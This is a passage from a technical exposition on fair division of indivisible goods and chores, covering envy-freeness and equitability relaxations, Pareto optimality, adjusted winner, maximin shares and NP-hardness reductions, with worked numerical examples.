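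PO is easy to achieve if fairness does not matter. When no item is worth exactly 0 to anyone, the agents can go one at a time, each taking every remaining item she likes, with the last agent also taking whatever is left. If Ann goes first, this gives the top row of the table. But *Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2026) proves that checking whether a given envy-free allocation is PO is coNP-hard, even for two agents with additive valuations, so a polynomial-time test would imply that P equals NP.

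If an exactly envy-free allocation exists for two such agents, then one exists that is also Pareto optimal. An agent is free of envy if and only if she gets at least half of her value for the grand bundle, and a Pareto improvement never lowers her value. Making Pareto improvements until none remain therefore keeps the allocation envy-free. This argument fails with more agents, because an improvement for one agent can make another envious. Aziz and colleagues cite a proof that, with more agents, deciding whether an envy-free and Pareto optimal allocation of goods exists is complete for a class believed to be harder than NP.

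A Pareto improvement can destroy EF1 even with two agents. Suppose agent 1 values one large item at 4 and six small items at 1 each, while agent 2 values all seven at 1 each. If agent 1 has three small items and agent 2 has the rest, agent 1 values its own bundle at 3 and the other at 7. Removing the large item lowers the 7 to 3, so the allocation is EF1. Trading agent 1's three small items for the large one raises agent 1's value from 3 to 4 and agent 2's from 4 to 6. But agent 2 now has all six small items, which agent 1 values at 5 even after one is removed, so the allocation is no longer EF1. An algorithm for EF1 and PO therefore can't simply start from an EF1 allocation and make Pareto improvements.

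### Adjusted winner for goods and chores

Aziz and colleagues solve the problem for two agents with additive valuations by generalizing adjusted winner, a rule that Steven Brams and Alan Taylor designed for goods that can be split. Their version handles indivisible goods and chores together:

1. Give each subjective item to the agent who likes it.
2. Call one agent the winner and the other the loser. Give the winner all the remaining goods and the loser all the remaining chores.
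3. For each of these items, divide the absolute value the loser gives it by the absolute value the winner gives it. Sort the items by this ratio, largest first.
4. Go down the list, moving each good from the winner to the loser and each chore from the loser to the winner. Stop as soon as the allocation is EF1 for the loser.

The list starts with the items that matter most to the loser relative to the winner, so each transfer helps the loser at a low cost to the winner. Aziz and colleagues give an instance with seven items:

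| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's value | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| Loser's value | 4 | −3 | 6 | 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Ratio | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The winner starts with items 1, 3 and 4, and the loser with the four chores. Item 3 is the most valuable good in the winner's bundle to the loser, so removing it is the best chance of ending the loser's envy:

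| Transfer | Winner's value | Loser's value | Loser's value for the winner's bundle | The same without item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 4 | −9 | 12 | 6 |
| item 1 to the loser | 3 | −5 | 8 | 2 |
| item 2 to the winner | 2 | −2 | 5 | −1 |
| item 3 to the loser | 0 | 4 | −1 | |

After the second transfer, the loser is still not satisfied, because −2 is less than −1. After the third, the loser does not envy the winner, and the algorithm stops. The winner holds items 2 and 4, worth 0 to her, and values the loser's bundle at −9, so she does not envy the loser either.

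Every allocation along the way is Pareto optimal. At any point, if the winner's values are multiplied by a number α between the ratios of the last item moved and the next one, each good belongs to the agent who values it more and each chore to the agent who minds it less. The allocation therefore maximizes α times the winner's value plus the loser's value. A Pareto improvement would raise this sum, so none exists.

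The algorithm must stop, because moving every item would give the loser all the agreed goods and none of the agreed chores. The final allocation is also EF1 for the winner. Suppose first that the loser still envies her. Then she does not envy the loser, because otherwise swapping their bundles would be a Pareto improvement.

Now suppose the loser has no envy but the winner does. Let X and Y be the winner's and the loser's bundles, excluding the last item moved. Before that move, the allocation was not EF1 for the loser, so the loser preferred X to Y. If the final allocation were not EF1 for the winner, she would prefer Y to X. Swapping X and Y in the earlier allocation, without moving the last item, would then have made both agents better off, which contradicts that allocation's Pareto optimality.

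Sorting m items takes O(m log m) steps. There are at most m transfers, each followed by a check of at most m items, so the total is O(m²).

The choice of winner affects the result. If Ann is the winner, the algorithm moves the desk to Ben and stops with values of 9 for Ann and 2 for Ben. If Ben is the winner, it moves the cleaning from Ann to him and stops with 3 for Ann and 9 for Ben. Neither run reaches the division worth 5 to each, because that division does not maximize any weighted sum of their values. If they could start from the allocation with values 3 and 9 and share the piano equally, Ann would have 6 and Ben 5.5, both more than 5.

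An allocation is fractionally Pareto optimal (fPO) if no other allocation, even one that splits items, makes some agent better off without making another worse off. The fPO allocations are exactly those that maximize a weighted sum of the agents' values for some positive weights. Adjusted winner always produces an fPO allocation, so it can fail to find a division that is both envy-free and equitable.

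### Where the two-agent result stops

The proof depends on additivity. Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026), in *When One Good Is Not Enough*, describe two agents with diminishing returns and eight goods for whom no EF1 allocation is Pareto optimal. Every EF1 allocation in their example gives each agent four goods, and each is worse for both agents than some division into three and five. Teh (2026), in *Fair Division with Strictly Increasing Valuations*, adapts the example so that every additional good adds some value. In the adapted example, one EF1 allocation gives the agents values of 46 and 50, while an uneven division gives them 47 and 53. Teh also proves that no such example exists with fewer than eight goods.

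Limits on how many items an agent may take can also rule out EF1. Suppose two agents must each take one item from a category containing a good worth 5 and a chore worth −5 to both. Whoever gets the chore values their own bundle at −5 and the other at 5. Removing the good leaves −5 against 0, and removing the chore leaves 0 against 5, so ending the envy requires removing both.

Shoshan, Hazon and Segal-Halevi proved that, for two agents with additive valuations and category limits, an allocation that satisfies both PO and this weaker guarantee, envy-freeness up to one good and one chore, always exists and can be found in polynomial time. Barman and Verma (2025) cite the result in *Introspectively Envy-Free and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Mixed Manna*. "Mixed manna" is a common name for items whose values may be positive or negative.

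The treatment of zero also matters for EFX. Suppose agent 1 values x1, x2 and x3 at 1, 0 and 100, and agent 2 values them at 0, 1 and 100. PO gives x1 to agent 1 and x2 to agent 2. If agent 1 also gets x3, agent 2 values its own bundle at 1 and agent 1's at 100, even after x1 is removed. This violates the version of EFX that tests zero-valued goods, and the same happens to agent 1 if agent 2 gets x3. If −1 replaces the zeros, as in the instance that has no EQX allocation, giving x3 to agent 1 is both EFX and PO, because agent 2 then considers x1 a chore.

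With more agents, deciding whether an EFX and PO allocation exists is NP-hard even under lexicographic preferences, in which an agent ranks the items by importance and each item outweighs all the less important ones together. *Fairly Allocating Goods and (Terrible) Chores* (2023) proves this even when agents agree on which items are chores.

According to *Fairly Dividing Mixtures of Goods and Chores under Lexicographic Preferences* (2022), if some agent's most important item is a good, an EFX and PO allocation always exists and a polynomial-time algorithm finds one. That agent takes her favourite item and every item that all the other agents consider a chore. She envies nobody because her favourite outweighs all other items, and the others see at most one good in her bundle.

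When all items are chores, *EFX for Additive Chores* (2026) gives instances, for every number of agents from four up, in which each agent's disutility for every chore is one of two values and no EFX allocation is PO. With four agents, an EFX allocation always exists in this setting, so the failure comes from also requiring PO.

### EQ1 and PO for two agents

Two agents may have no allocation that is both EQ1 and PO, even when they assign the same total value to the items. In the earlier instance, agent 1 values three items at 4, 4 and −8, and agent 2 values them at −1, −1 and 2. Every item is subjective, so the only PO allocation gives each item to the agent who values it positively. This allocation gives them values of 8 and 2 and is not EQ1.

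Type-normalization prevents this. Hosseini and Sethia note that if every item is subjective and two agents assign the same total value to their goods, every PO allocation is exactly equitable, because each agent receives all her goods and nothing else.

They also prove that EQ1 and PO are compatible for two agents with type-normalized values in {−1, 0, 1}, and that an allocation satisfying both can be found in polynomial time. The counting argument for values of 1 and −1 still works. Because the agents' totals for goods match, each agent has the same number of items that only she likes, and PO gives her those items. If one agent dislikes an item and the other values it at 0, the other takes it and loses nothing. The items worth 1 to both or −1 to both can then be divided so that the gap between the agents' values stays at 0 or 1.

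The adjusted winner transfers extend this to all type-normalized additive valuations. Let G be the total value each agent assigns to her goods, which is the same for both agents. When agent 1 is the winner, she starts with all her goods and no chores, so she has value G and agent 2 has at most G. If all the transfers took place, agent 2 would have G and agent 1 would have at most G. So unless the agents start with equal value, some transfer takes agent 1 from having more than agent 2 to having the same or less.

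The crossing argument for EQ1 applies to that transfer, so at least one of the allocations just before and just after it is EQ1. If the moved item is a good, the allocation that gives it to the agent who is poorer without it is EQ1, and if it is a chore, the allocation that gives it to the agent who is richer without it is EQ1. Both allocations are PO, so the EQ1 allocation is also PO.

For Ann and Ben, the crossing happens when the piano moves from Ann to Ben, which changes their values from 9 and 2 to 3 and 9. Without the piano, Ann has 3 and Ben has 2, so Ben keeps it. The result is EQ1, but another Pareto optimal division is equitable and worth 5 to each.

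### EQ1 and PO for three or more agents

With three agents, EQ1 and PO can conflict even if the valuations are type-normalized and every value is 1 or −1. In an example from Hosseini and Sethia, agent 1 likes three items and dislikes three others, and agents 2 and 3 have the opposite tastes:

| | o1, o2, o3 | o4, o5, o6 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 each | −1 each |
| Agents 2 and 3 | −1 each | 1 each |

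PO requires giving o1, o2 and o3 to agent 1, whose value is then 3. Agents 2 and 3 must share the other three items, so one of them gets a value of at most 1. Removing one of agent 1's items still leaves her with 2, so the allocation is not EQ1. Matching totals do not prevent this because no one else wants the items agent 1 likes, while agents 2 and 3 want the same ones.

EQ1 is possible if we give up PO. If agent 2 takes o3, o4 and o5 and agent 3 takes o6, the values are 2, 1 and 1, so the allocation is EQ1. It is not PO, because moving o3 to agent 1 would make both her and agent 2 better off. EF1 and PO are compatible in this example, since an allocation that gives agent 1 her three favourites, agent 2 two items and agent 3 one item satisfies both.

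An extra chore can resolve the conflict. If all three agents value a seventh item at −1, agent 1 can take it, and the values become 2, 2 and 1.

Hosseini and Sethia prove that deciding whether an EQ1 and PO allocation exists is strongly NP-hard, even for type-normalized valuations. The reduction is from 3-Partition. As an example, suppose the task is to split nine integers that add up to 300 into three triples of sum 100. The instance has an item for each integer, two extra items d1 and d2, three agents who value the integer items at the integers themselves, and a fourth agent:

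| | First eight integer items | Ninth integer item | d1 | d2 | Total of goods | Total of chores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1, 2 and 3 | the integers | the integer | −100 | 0 | 300 | −100 |
| Agent 4 | 0 each | −100 | 100 | 200 | 300 | −100 |

PO requires that d1 and d2 go to agent 4, the only one who likes them, and that the integer items go to the other three. Agent 4 then has 300, or 100 after removing d2, the more valuable of the two. The other agents hold no chores whose removal could help them, so EQ1 requires each of them to have at least 100. Their bundles add up to 300, so each must have exactly 100. An EQ1 and PO allocation therefore exists only if the integers split into three groups of sum 100. Each group is a triple because, in the standard form of 3-Partition, every integer lies strictly between a quarter and a half of the target sum. Conversely, any such split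 gives an EQ1 allocation, and it is PO because every item goes to an agent who values it most.

When all values are −1, 0 or 1, an allocation that is EQ1 and PO can be found in polynomial time whenever one exists, for any number of agents and without normalization. Hosseini and Sethia first take the items that somebody likes and change every −1 for them to 0, so that these items are all goods. They then allocate these items to maximize Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the agents' values, which takes polynomial time when every value is 0 or 1. Each item that nobody likes goes to an agent who values it at 0, if there is one. The rest go one at a time to whichever agent has the highest total value at that point.

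### EF1 and PO for three or more agents

When all items are goods and valuations are additive, an allocation that is both EF1 and PO always exists. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that maximizing Nash welfare produces one. This method does not extend to chores, and Barman and Verma cite a proof that no comparable welfare function guarantees EF1 for them. For years, EF1 and PO allocations of chores were known to exist only in special cases, such as three agents. In 2025, Ryoga Mahara proved that chores with additive valuations always have an allocation that is EF1 and fPO, for any number of agents.

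The question is still open for goods and chores together. *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Mixed Manna* (Barman, HV and colleagues, 2025) described it in July 2025 as open even for three agents with additive valuations, and *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness for Mixed Goods and Chores* (Aziz, Bu and colleagues, 2026) still listed it as open a year later. The answer is yes for identical valuations, for lexicographic preferences where some agent's top item is a good, and for instances where every value is −α, 0 or β for fixed positive numbers α and β.

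Mackenzie and Suzuki showed in 2026 that the strategy behind many earlier proofs cannot work for mixed items. Those proofs obtain PO by finding an fPO allocation, but some instances with three agents and four items have no allocation that is both EF1 and fPO. In one such instance the agents even agree on which items are goods:

| | g | c1 | c2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −4 |
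| Agents 2 and 3 | 5 | −2 | −2 | −5 |

EF1 restricts the allocation in two ways:

- **One agent must hold both g and C.** Otherwise the agent with C envies the agent with g by at least 5 if she is agent 1, or by at least 6 if she is agent 2 or 3. Removing one item reduces this envy by at most 4 or 5 respectively.
- **Neither of the other two agents can hold both c1 and c2.** After removing one of them she would still have a negative value and envy the third agent, who has nothing.

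An fPO allocation maximizes a weighted sum of the agents' values, with some positive weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. Suppose agent 1 holds g and C. Since she holds g and agent 2 does not, 3w₁ ≥ 5w₂. Since she also holds C, 4w₁ ≤ 5w₂. Together these give 4w₁ ≤ 3w₁, which is impossible.

Suppose instead that agent 2 holds g and C. Comparing her with agent 3 on both items gives w₂ = w₃, and comparing her with agent 1 on g gives 5w₂ ≥ 3w₁. Agent 1 can hold at most one of c1 and c2, so agent 2 or 3 holds at least one of them, which requires 2w₂ ≤ w₁. Then 5w₂ ≥ 3w₁ ≥ 6w₂, which is also impossible. The same argument applies if agent 3 holds g and C.

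Giving everything to agent 2 is nevertheless EF1 and PO. Her value is −4, which rises to 1 if C is removed, and the other agents do not envy her because they value the full set negatively. The allocation is not fPO, because agent 1 could take c1, c2 and two-thirds of g at no net loss, which would raise agent 2's value from −4 to −10/3. A proof that EF1 and PO are always compatible for mixed items therefore has to allow for allocations that are PO but not fPO.

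### Envy-freeness up to a few reallocations

A different relaxation of envy-freeness is always compatible with PO. An allocation is envy-free up to k reallocations (EFR-k) if there is a set R of at most k items such that, for each agent, some reassignment of the items in R would remove her envy. The set R is the same for all agents, but the reassignment may differ between them. Barman and colleagues prove that n agents with additive valuations over mixed items always have an allocation that is EFR-(n−1) and PO, and that the reassigned allocations can be PO as well.

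The proof assigns each agent a weight and gives each item to an agent whose weighted value for it is highest. When all the weights are positive, the resulting allocation is PO. In any PO allocation, at least one agent envies nobody, because if everyone envied somebody, some of the agents would form a cycle in which each envies the next, and giving each of them the next agent's bundle would make them all better off.

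Each agent has a set of weights for which some allocation of this kind leaves her without envy. The Knaster–Kuratowski–Mazurkiewicz (KKM) theorem, a result in topology about sets that cover a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, shows that these n sets have a point in common. With the weights at that point, each agent has an allocation that leaves her without envy, and all n allocations maximize the same weighted sum.

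These allocations can differ only on items for which several agents tie for the highest weighted value. Barman and colleagues slightly perturb the values so that the graph linking each tied item to the agents who tie for it has no cycles. With n agents and k tied items, such a graph has at most n + k − 1 links. Each tied item has at least two links, so 2k ≤ n + k − 1, which gives k ≤ n − 1.

With two agents, R contains a single item. If we multiply Ann's values by 7/6, she and Ben tie for the piano. Whichever of them gets it has a value of 9 and does not envy the other.

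For any fixed number of agents n, Barman and colleagues find an allocation that is both EFR-(n−1) and PO in polynomial time. If PO is not required, they can find an EFR-(n−1) allocation in polynomial time even when the number of agents is part of the input. Some instances with only chores have no EFR-(n−2) allocation, so n − 1 cannot be lowered in general.

### Introspective EF1

Barman and Verma obtain a guarantee closer to EF1. An allocation is introspectively envy-free up to one item (IEF1) if each agent could end all her envy by either removing one chore from her own bundle or adding one good to it. The added good may come from any other agent's bundle, but the addition is hypothetical and nobody else's bundle changes.

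With additive valuations, adding a good from the envied bundle to one's own reduces envy by the same amount as removing that good from the envied bundle. Every EF1 allocation is therefore IEF1, and the two notions are equivalent for two agents. With three or more agents, they differ because the added good may belong to someone other than the envied agent.

The instance with g, c1, c2 and C shows the difference. Suppose agent 1 takes c1 and c2, agent 2 takes g and C, and agent 3 takes nothing, for values of −2, 0 and 0. Only agent 1 is envious, since she values agent 2's bundle at −1 and agent 3's empty bundle at 0. Removing either chore would leave her with −1, so she would still envy agent 3 and the allocation is not EF1. Adding g, which agent 2 holds, would raise her value to 1 and end her envy, so the allocation is IEF1. It is also fPO, because it maximizes the weighted sum in which agent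 1's values count one and a half times as much as the others'.

Barman and Verma prove that an IEF1 and fPO allocation always exists for mixed items with additive valuations. When all items are chores, IEF1 is the same as EF1, so the theorem includes Mahara's result. The proof sets each item's price to the highest weighted value that any agent has for it. Each agent receives only items for which her weighted value is highest, so the price of her bundle equals her weighted value for it. The price of any other bundle is at least her weighted value for that bundle. She therefore has no envy if no bundle has a higher price than hers.

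The KKM theorem again gives suitable weights and, for each agent, an allocation in which no bundle has a higher price than hers. An algorithm then combines these n allocations into one by passing tied items along a tree of agents and items. It takes at most n rounds, and each round makes one more agent satisfy IEF1.

Items valued at 0 cause a difficulty. If one agent values every item at 1 and another values them all at 0, the first gets everything under any positive weights, and the second never has a bundle with the highest price. Barman and Verma solve this by adding an artificial item with a small positive value for everyone and perturbing the other values. A limiting argument then transfers the result to the original instance.

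The KKM theorem guarantees that the right weights exist but does not give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding them. Proportionality up to one item is a weaker notion, under which each agent could reach 1/n of her value for all the items by adding one good to her bundle or removing one chore from it. Liu and colleagues report that a polynomial-time algorithm always finds a Pareto-optimal allocation of mixed items with this property.

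## Maximin shares with goods and chores together

Proportionality up to one item compares each agent's bundle with a fixed fraction of her value for all the items. The maximin share (MMS) is also a threshold, but it accounts for the fact that items can't be split. An agent's share is the most she can secure by dividing the items into as many bundles as there are agents and receiving the worst one. An MMS allocation gives every agent at least her share. Eric Budish introduced the notion in 2011 for allocating university courses, according to *Maximin share allocations for two types of items* (Chen, Wong and Zhang, 2026).

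Ann can put the cooking in one bundle and the piano, the desk and the cleaning in the other, and each bundle is worth 3 to her. Her total is 6, so no division has a worse bundle worth more than 3, and 3 is her share. Ben's total is also 6, but no bundle is worth exactly 3 to him. The best he can do is to set the desk, worth 4, against everything else, worth 2, so his share is 2. Four of the sixteen allocations give both of them their shares:

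| Ann's bundle | Ben's bundle | Values of Ann and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| cooking | piano, desk, cleaning | 3 and 9 |
| piano, cooking, cleaning | desk | 4 and 4 |
| desk, cooking | piano, cleaning | 5 and 5 |
| piano, cooking | desk, cleaning | 9 and 2 |

Ben envies Ann in the last row, where he values her bundle at 4. He still has as much as he could have guaranteed himself by dividing the items into two piles and taking the worse one.

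With additive valuations, an agent's share is never more than her total value for the items divided by the number of agents, because the worst bundle is worth at most the average. Every envy-free allocation is therefore MMS. An agent's share is at least 0 exactly when her total value is at least 0, since she can put everything in one bundle and leave the others empty.

An agent's maximin share depends on her own valuation and not on anyone else's, so disagreement between agents can't make it harder to compute. Any extra difficulty must come from mixing goods and chores.

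### A share that cannot be approximated

Even for goods alone, computing a share exactly is NP-hard. If two agents value the goods at the integers in a Partition list with total 2T, the share is T exactly when the list splits evenly. Approximating the share is much easier. Liu and colleagues cite Gerhard Woeginger's 1997 polynomial-time approximation scheme, which for any fixed ε > 0 finds a division whose worst bundle is worth at least 1 − ε times the share. Similar schemes exist for chores alone. These schemes don't solve Partition, because a list that just misses an even split has a share of T − 1, which an approximation can't reliably distinguish from T.

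Kulkarni, Mehta and Taki (2020) prove in *Indivisible Mixed Manna* that when goods and chores occur together, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate an agent's maximin share within any constant factor unless P equals NP.

The proof reduces from Partition. Given positive integers with total 2T and a whole number K of at least 2, it turns each integer a into a good worth Ka and adds two chores worth 1 − KT each. The paper's numbers correspond to K = 4. The items are worth 2KT + 2(1 − KT) = 2 in total, so with two agents the share is at most 1. It is also at least 0.

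If the integers split evenly, each bundle can take half of them and one chore. Its value is KT + 1 − KT = 1, so the share is 1. If they don't split evenly, no division gives both bundles a positive value:

- **One chore in each bundle.** One of the bundles has integers adding up to at most T − 1, so it is worth at most K(T − 1) + 1 − KT = 1 − K, which is negative.
- **Both chores in the same bundle.** If that bundle also has all the goods, the other is empty and worth 0. Otherwise it lacks at least one good, worth K or more, and is worth at most 2 − K, which is 0 or less.

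The share is then 0. With K = 2, the two lists used earlier to illustrate Partition give these instances:

| | List 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | List 3, 3, 3, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| T | 15 | 7 |
| Goods | 8, 10, 12, 14, 16 | 6, 6, 6, 10 |
| Each chore | −29 | −13 |
| Best division with the chores apart | 1 and 1 | 3 and −1 |
| Best division with the chores together | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Share | 1 | 0 |

K = 1 would not work. The list 1, 3 can't be split evenly, but with K = 1 it gives goods worth 1 and 3 and two chores worth −1 each. Putting both chores with the larger good then makes each bundle worth 1.

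An algorithm that approximates the maximin share within a factor α, however small, would solve Partition, because it must return a positive number when the share is 1 and 0 when the share is 0. Finding an allocation is also hard, even when two agents agree on the value of every item. Such agents always have an MMS allocation, but an algorithm that always gave each of them even a millionth of her share would solve Partition.

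Mixing goods and chores causes the trouble because large goods can cancel large chores and leave a maximin share that is tiny by comparison. In the reduction, an error of one unit in any good is as large as the share. When all items are goods, an item worth more than the share can fill a bundle by itself, so its exact value doesn't matter.

EFX doesn't have this problem. If the cutter sorts the items of the first list by absolute value and applies Aziz and Rey's rule, she gets one pile with 16, 10, 8 and a chore, worth 5 to her, and another with 14, 12 and a chore, worth −3. This cut is EFX, but if the chooser takes the first pile, the cutter gets −3, although her maximin share is 1. She would have got 0 if the chooser had received all the items.

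For two agents the hardness is only weak. Listing the reachable sums, as for Partition, gives the exact share in pseudo-polynomial time.

### When approximation becomes possible again

In the reduction, the items are worth 2 in total, while the chores alone are worth about −2KT. Kulkarni and colleagues exclude such near-cancellation by fixing a constant τ > 0 and requiring the absolute value of an agent's total to be at least τ times the total of her goods or the absolute total of her chores, whichever is smaller. Ann meets this condition with τ = 1, because her total is 6 and her chores are worth −5. For a fixed number of agents, the condition is enough for an approximation scheme.

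When the total is positive, the scheme first rescales the values so that all n bundles together are worth n, so the share is at most 1. An item is big if its absolute value is at least ε/2. The condition limits the total value of the goods to n(1 + 1/τ) and the total absolute value of the chores to n/τ, so there are at most (2n/ε)(1 + 2/τ) big items, regardless of how many items there are in all. The algorithm can therefore try every division of the big items.

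For each division, the algorithm adds small chores to any bundle worth more than 1. If this brings every bundle down to 1 or less, it adds the remaining small items to the bundles, one bundle at a time, until each is worth at least 1 − ε. Adding one small item cannot raise a bundle from below 1 − ε to above 1, so enough value is left for the other bundles. If the small chores run out first, the algorithm sets aside the bundles that are already worth enough and handles the rest separately. In the Partition instances every item is big, so the method would amount to exhaustive search.

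According to Liu and colleagues, a later paper by Kulkarni and colleagues gives an approximation scheme when the absolute value of the maximin share is at least 1/p of the total of the goods or of the chores, for some constant p.

A bound on near-cancellation is not enough if the number of agents can grow. Kulkarni and colleagues show this by adding agents and an equal number of small goods to the two-agent instance until the total is no longer tiny compared with the chores. The proof as written has a gap, because the number of extra agents grows in proportion to T and is therefore exponential in the number of digits. The construction has polynomial size only when the integers are small, and Partition is easy in that case.

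A reduction from 3-Partition, which is hard even for small integers, closes the gap. Suppose 3r integers must be split into r triples that each sum to B. The instance has n agents, a good worth 2a for each integer a, r chores worth 1 − 2B each, and n − r small goods worth 1 each. All values are integers and the total is n, so if the share is positive, every bundle in an optimal division is worth exactly 1. At most r bundles contain a chore, so at least n − r contain only goods. Each of these must be a single small good, because the other goods have even values, so together they use up the small goods. Each of the other r bundles must therefore contain one chore and goods whose integers sum to B. The share is 1 if the integers can be split as required and 0 if they can't, and n needs to be only about 2τrB.

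### Allocations that are also Pareto optimal

For any number of agents, if an MMS allocation exists, then one that is also Pareto optimal exists, because a Pareto improvement never lowers any agent's value and so leaves every agent with at least her maximin share.

An allocation is α-MMS, with α between 0 and 1, if every agent with a non-negative share gets at least α times it and every agent with a negative share gets at least 1/α times it. Kulkarni and colleagues give an algorithm for a fixed number of agents who all satisfy the condition on their totals. For given α, ε and γ, it either returns an allocation that is (α − ε)-MMS and nearly Pareto optimal, or reports that no α-MMS allocation exists. Nearly Pareto optimal means that no other allocation improves every agent's value by more than a factor of 1 + γ. A binary search over α then finds a factor close to the best the instance allows.

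The algorithm tries every allocation of the big items. For each one, it treats the small items as divisible and uses a linear program to maximize the sum of the agents' values, subject to each agent getting at least α times her share. It can rearrange the solution so that at most n − 1 items are split. It then gives each split item whole to one agent, and because these items are small, everyone still has at least α − ε times her share. The result is nearly Pareto optimal because any allocation that improved everyone's value by more than the factor 1 + γ would also satisfy the constraints and have a sum above the maximum.

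The algorithm needs no further condition when the agents disagree about which items are goods. It counts an item as a good if at least one agent likes it.

### Which allocations exist

Two agents with additive valuations always have an MMS allocation, even when they disagree about which items are good. Cut-and-choose finds one if the cutter makes both bundles worth at least her maximin share, because the chooser gets at least half of her own total value, which is never less than her share. Alice and Bob have no EQ1 allocation, because he wants both items and she wants neither. Their shares are −1 for Alice and 1 for Bob, so giving Bob both items is an MMS allocation, with values of 0 for Alice and 2 for Bob.

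For three or more agents, an MMS allocation can fail to exist even when all items are goods, as David Kurokawa, Ariel Procaccia and Junxing Wang proved. The shortfall is limited in that case. Ezra and Garbuz (2026), in *Improved Impossibility Bounds for Maximin Share Allocations*, list the best known guarantees and prove new limits on them:

| Items | Every instance has an allocation that gives each agent | No general guarantee can be better than |
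|---|---|---|
| Goods | at least 7/9 of her share | 20/21 |
| Chores | a burden of at most 13/11 of her share | 31/30 |

For mixed items there is no such guarantee. Kulkarni and colleagues describe an instance with three agents, twelve goods and three chores in which no allocation is α-MMS for any α > 0. They start from an instance by Kurokawa and colleagues in which every good is worth a little over a million. Each agent can divide the goods into three bundles, each worth exactly 4,055,000 to her, but no allocation gives all three agents that much. Since all values are whole numbers, at least one agent always falls short by 1 or more.

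Kulkarni and colleagues then add three chores, each worth −4,054,999.75 to everyone. Each agent can add one chore to each of her bundles, which gives her a maximin share of 0.25. However, no allocation gives all three agents a positive value. If each agent has one chore, each needs goods worth at least 4,055,000, which is impossible. Otherwise some agent has no chore and needs at least one good, which leaves at most eleven goods to outweigh three chores. Outweighing each chore takes at least four goods, so at least one agent ends up with 0 or less.

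With the chores added, a shortfall of less than one part in four million becomes the loss of the entire share. All three agents agree on which items are goods, so the failure doesn't depend on subjective items.

Exact MMS allocations do exist for some mixed instances. Hsu (2025) proves in *Fair Division of Indivisible Items* that n agents have one if there are at most n + 5 items and at least one of these conditions holds:

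- there are at most three agents;
- some agent's share is non-negative;
- every item is a chore for everyone.

The bound n + 5 is the best possible of its kind, because some instances with three agents and nine goods have no allocation that gives every agent her maximin share. Proofs for goods alone often give one item to one agent and continue with the rest, since this never lowers another agent's share. With chores, this step can lower a share. For example, if two agents divide four chores worth −1 each, each agent's share is −2. If one agent takes a single chore and leaves, the other must do the remaining three, and her share falls to −3. Hsu's methods leave open only the instances with four or more agents in which every agent has a negative share and considers some items goods and others chores.

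Chen and colleagues proved in October 2026 that when there are only two types of item, one a good for everyone and the other a chore for everyone, an MMS allocation always exists and a polynomial-time algorithm finds it. For lexicographic preferences, Liu and colleagues report an efficient method for finding an allocation that is both MMS and Pareto optimal.

*The Existence of Maximin Share Allocations is Δ₂ᴾ-complete* (2026) shows that deciding whether an MMS allocation exists is, in general, complete for Δ₂ᴾ, the class of problems that can be solved in polynomial time given instant answers to questions in NP. The problem belongs to this class even for mixed items, because we can find each agent's share by repeatedly asking whether she can secure a given amount, and then ask whether some allocation gives all agents their shares.

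### What disagreement adds

Disagreement about the ranking of the items never makes MMS allocations harder to achieve, and it can make them easier. Hsu uses a result by Sylvain Bouveret and Michel Lemaître that compares an instance with a sorted version, in which every agent keeps the same list of values but assigns the largest to item 1, the next largest to item 2, and so on. Each agent's maximin share is the same in both versions, and if the sorted version has an MMS allocation, so does the original.

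The agents convert the allocation by picking from the original items one at a time, with turn k going to whoever has item k in the sorted version. Only k − 1 items have been taken by then, so at least one of that agent's k most valued items is left, and she values her pick at least as much as item k in the sorted version. This holds for both goods and chores.

Sorted from highest to lowest, Ann's values are 6, 3, 2, −5 and Ben's are 7, 4, −2, −3. If Ann gets the second item and Ben gets the rest, she receives 3 and he receives 2, exactly their maximin shares. In the original instance, Ben then picks the piano, Ann picks the cooking, and Ben picks the desk and the cleaning. This gives Ann a value of 3 and Ben a value of 9.

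Agents can still disagree about an item's sign after sorting. Item 3 is worth 2 to Ann and −2 to Ben, because she likes three items and he likes only two. If the agents like equally many items, sorting leaves no subjective items. In the three-item instance without an EQX allocation, both agents have the same sorted values, 100, 1 and −1, so an MMS allocation exists.

The hardness proofs for mixed items use identical agents, and the three agents in the example with no α-MMS allocation agree on the sign of every item. The case that Hsu leaves open also includes instances with objective valuations. None of these results shows that MMS is harder for subjective valuations than for objective ones. For EQX with two agents, by contrast, two small subjective items are enough to make an easy problem NP-hard. The theorem of Chen and colleagues doesn't rule out such a difference for MMS, since it doesn't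 cover a type of item that some agents like and others dislike.

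## Equitability for three or more agents

Equitability is harder to achieve when agents disagree about which items are good, and harder still with a third agent. For two agents with additive valuations, one pass through the items is enough to determine whether an EQ1 allocation exists, but for three agents the same problem is NP-complete.

### When the totals differ in sign

Hosseini and Sethia proved hardness for four agents by a reduction from Partition. Take positive integers that add up to 2T. The instance has one item for each integer and four further items, d1 to d4:

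| | Integer items | Each of d1 to d4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | the integers themselves | −3T | −10T |
| Agents 3 and 4 | 0 each | T | 4T |

No EQ1 allocation gives agent 1 or agent 2 two of the d items. Integer items can add at most 2T to her −6T, and removing one d item still leaves her at −T or lower, while agents 3 and 4 never fall below 0. Three cases remain:

- **Agents 1 and 2 hold no d item.** Agents 3 and 4 share all four, so one of them has at least 2T, or T after a removal. Agents 1 and 2 have no chores to remove, so each needs integer items worth at least T.
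- **Agents 1 and 2 hold one d item each.** Agents 3 and 4 share the other two, so one of them has at least T. Agents 1 and 2 can catch up only by removing their d items, and then each again needs integer items worth at least T.
- **Only one of them, say agent 1, holds a d item.** One of agents 3 and 4 now has at least 2T. Agent 1 needs integer items worth 2T and agent 2 needs T, but only 2T is available.

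An EQ1 allocation therefore splits the integers into two groups of sum T. Conversely, if the integers split evenly, agents 1 and 2 can take one group each, and agents 3 and 4 can take two d items each. The agents' values are then T, T, 2T and 2T, so the allocation is EQ1.

The paper does not treat three agents, but the reduction still works without agent 4 and d4:

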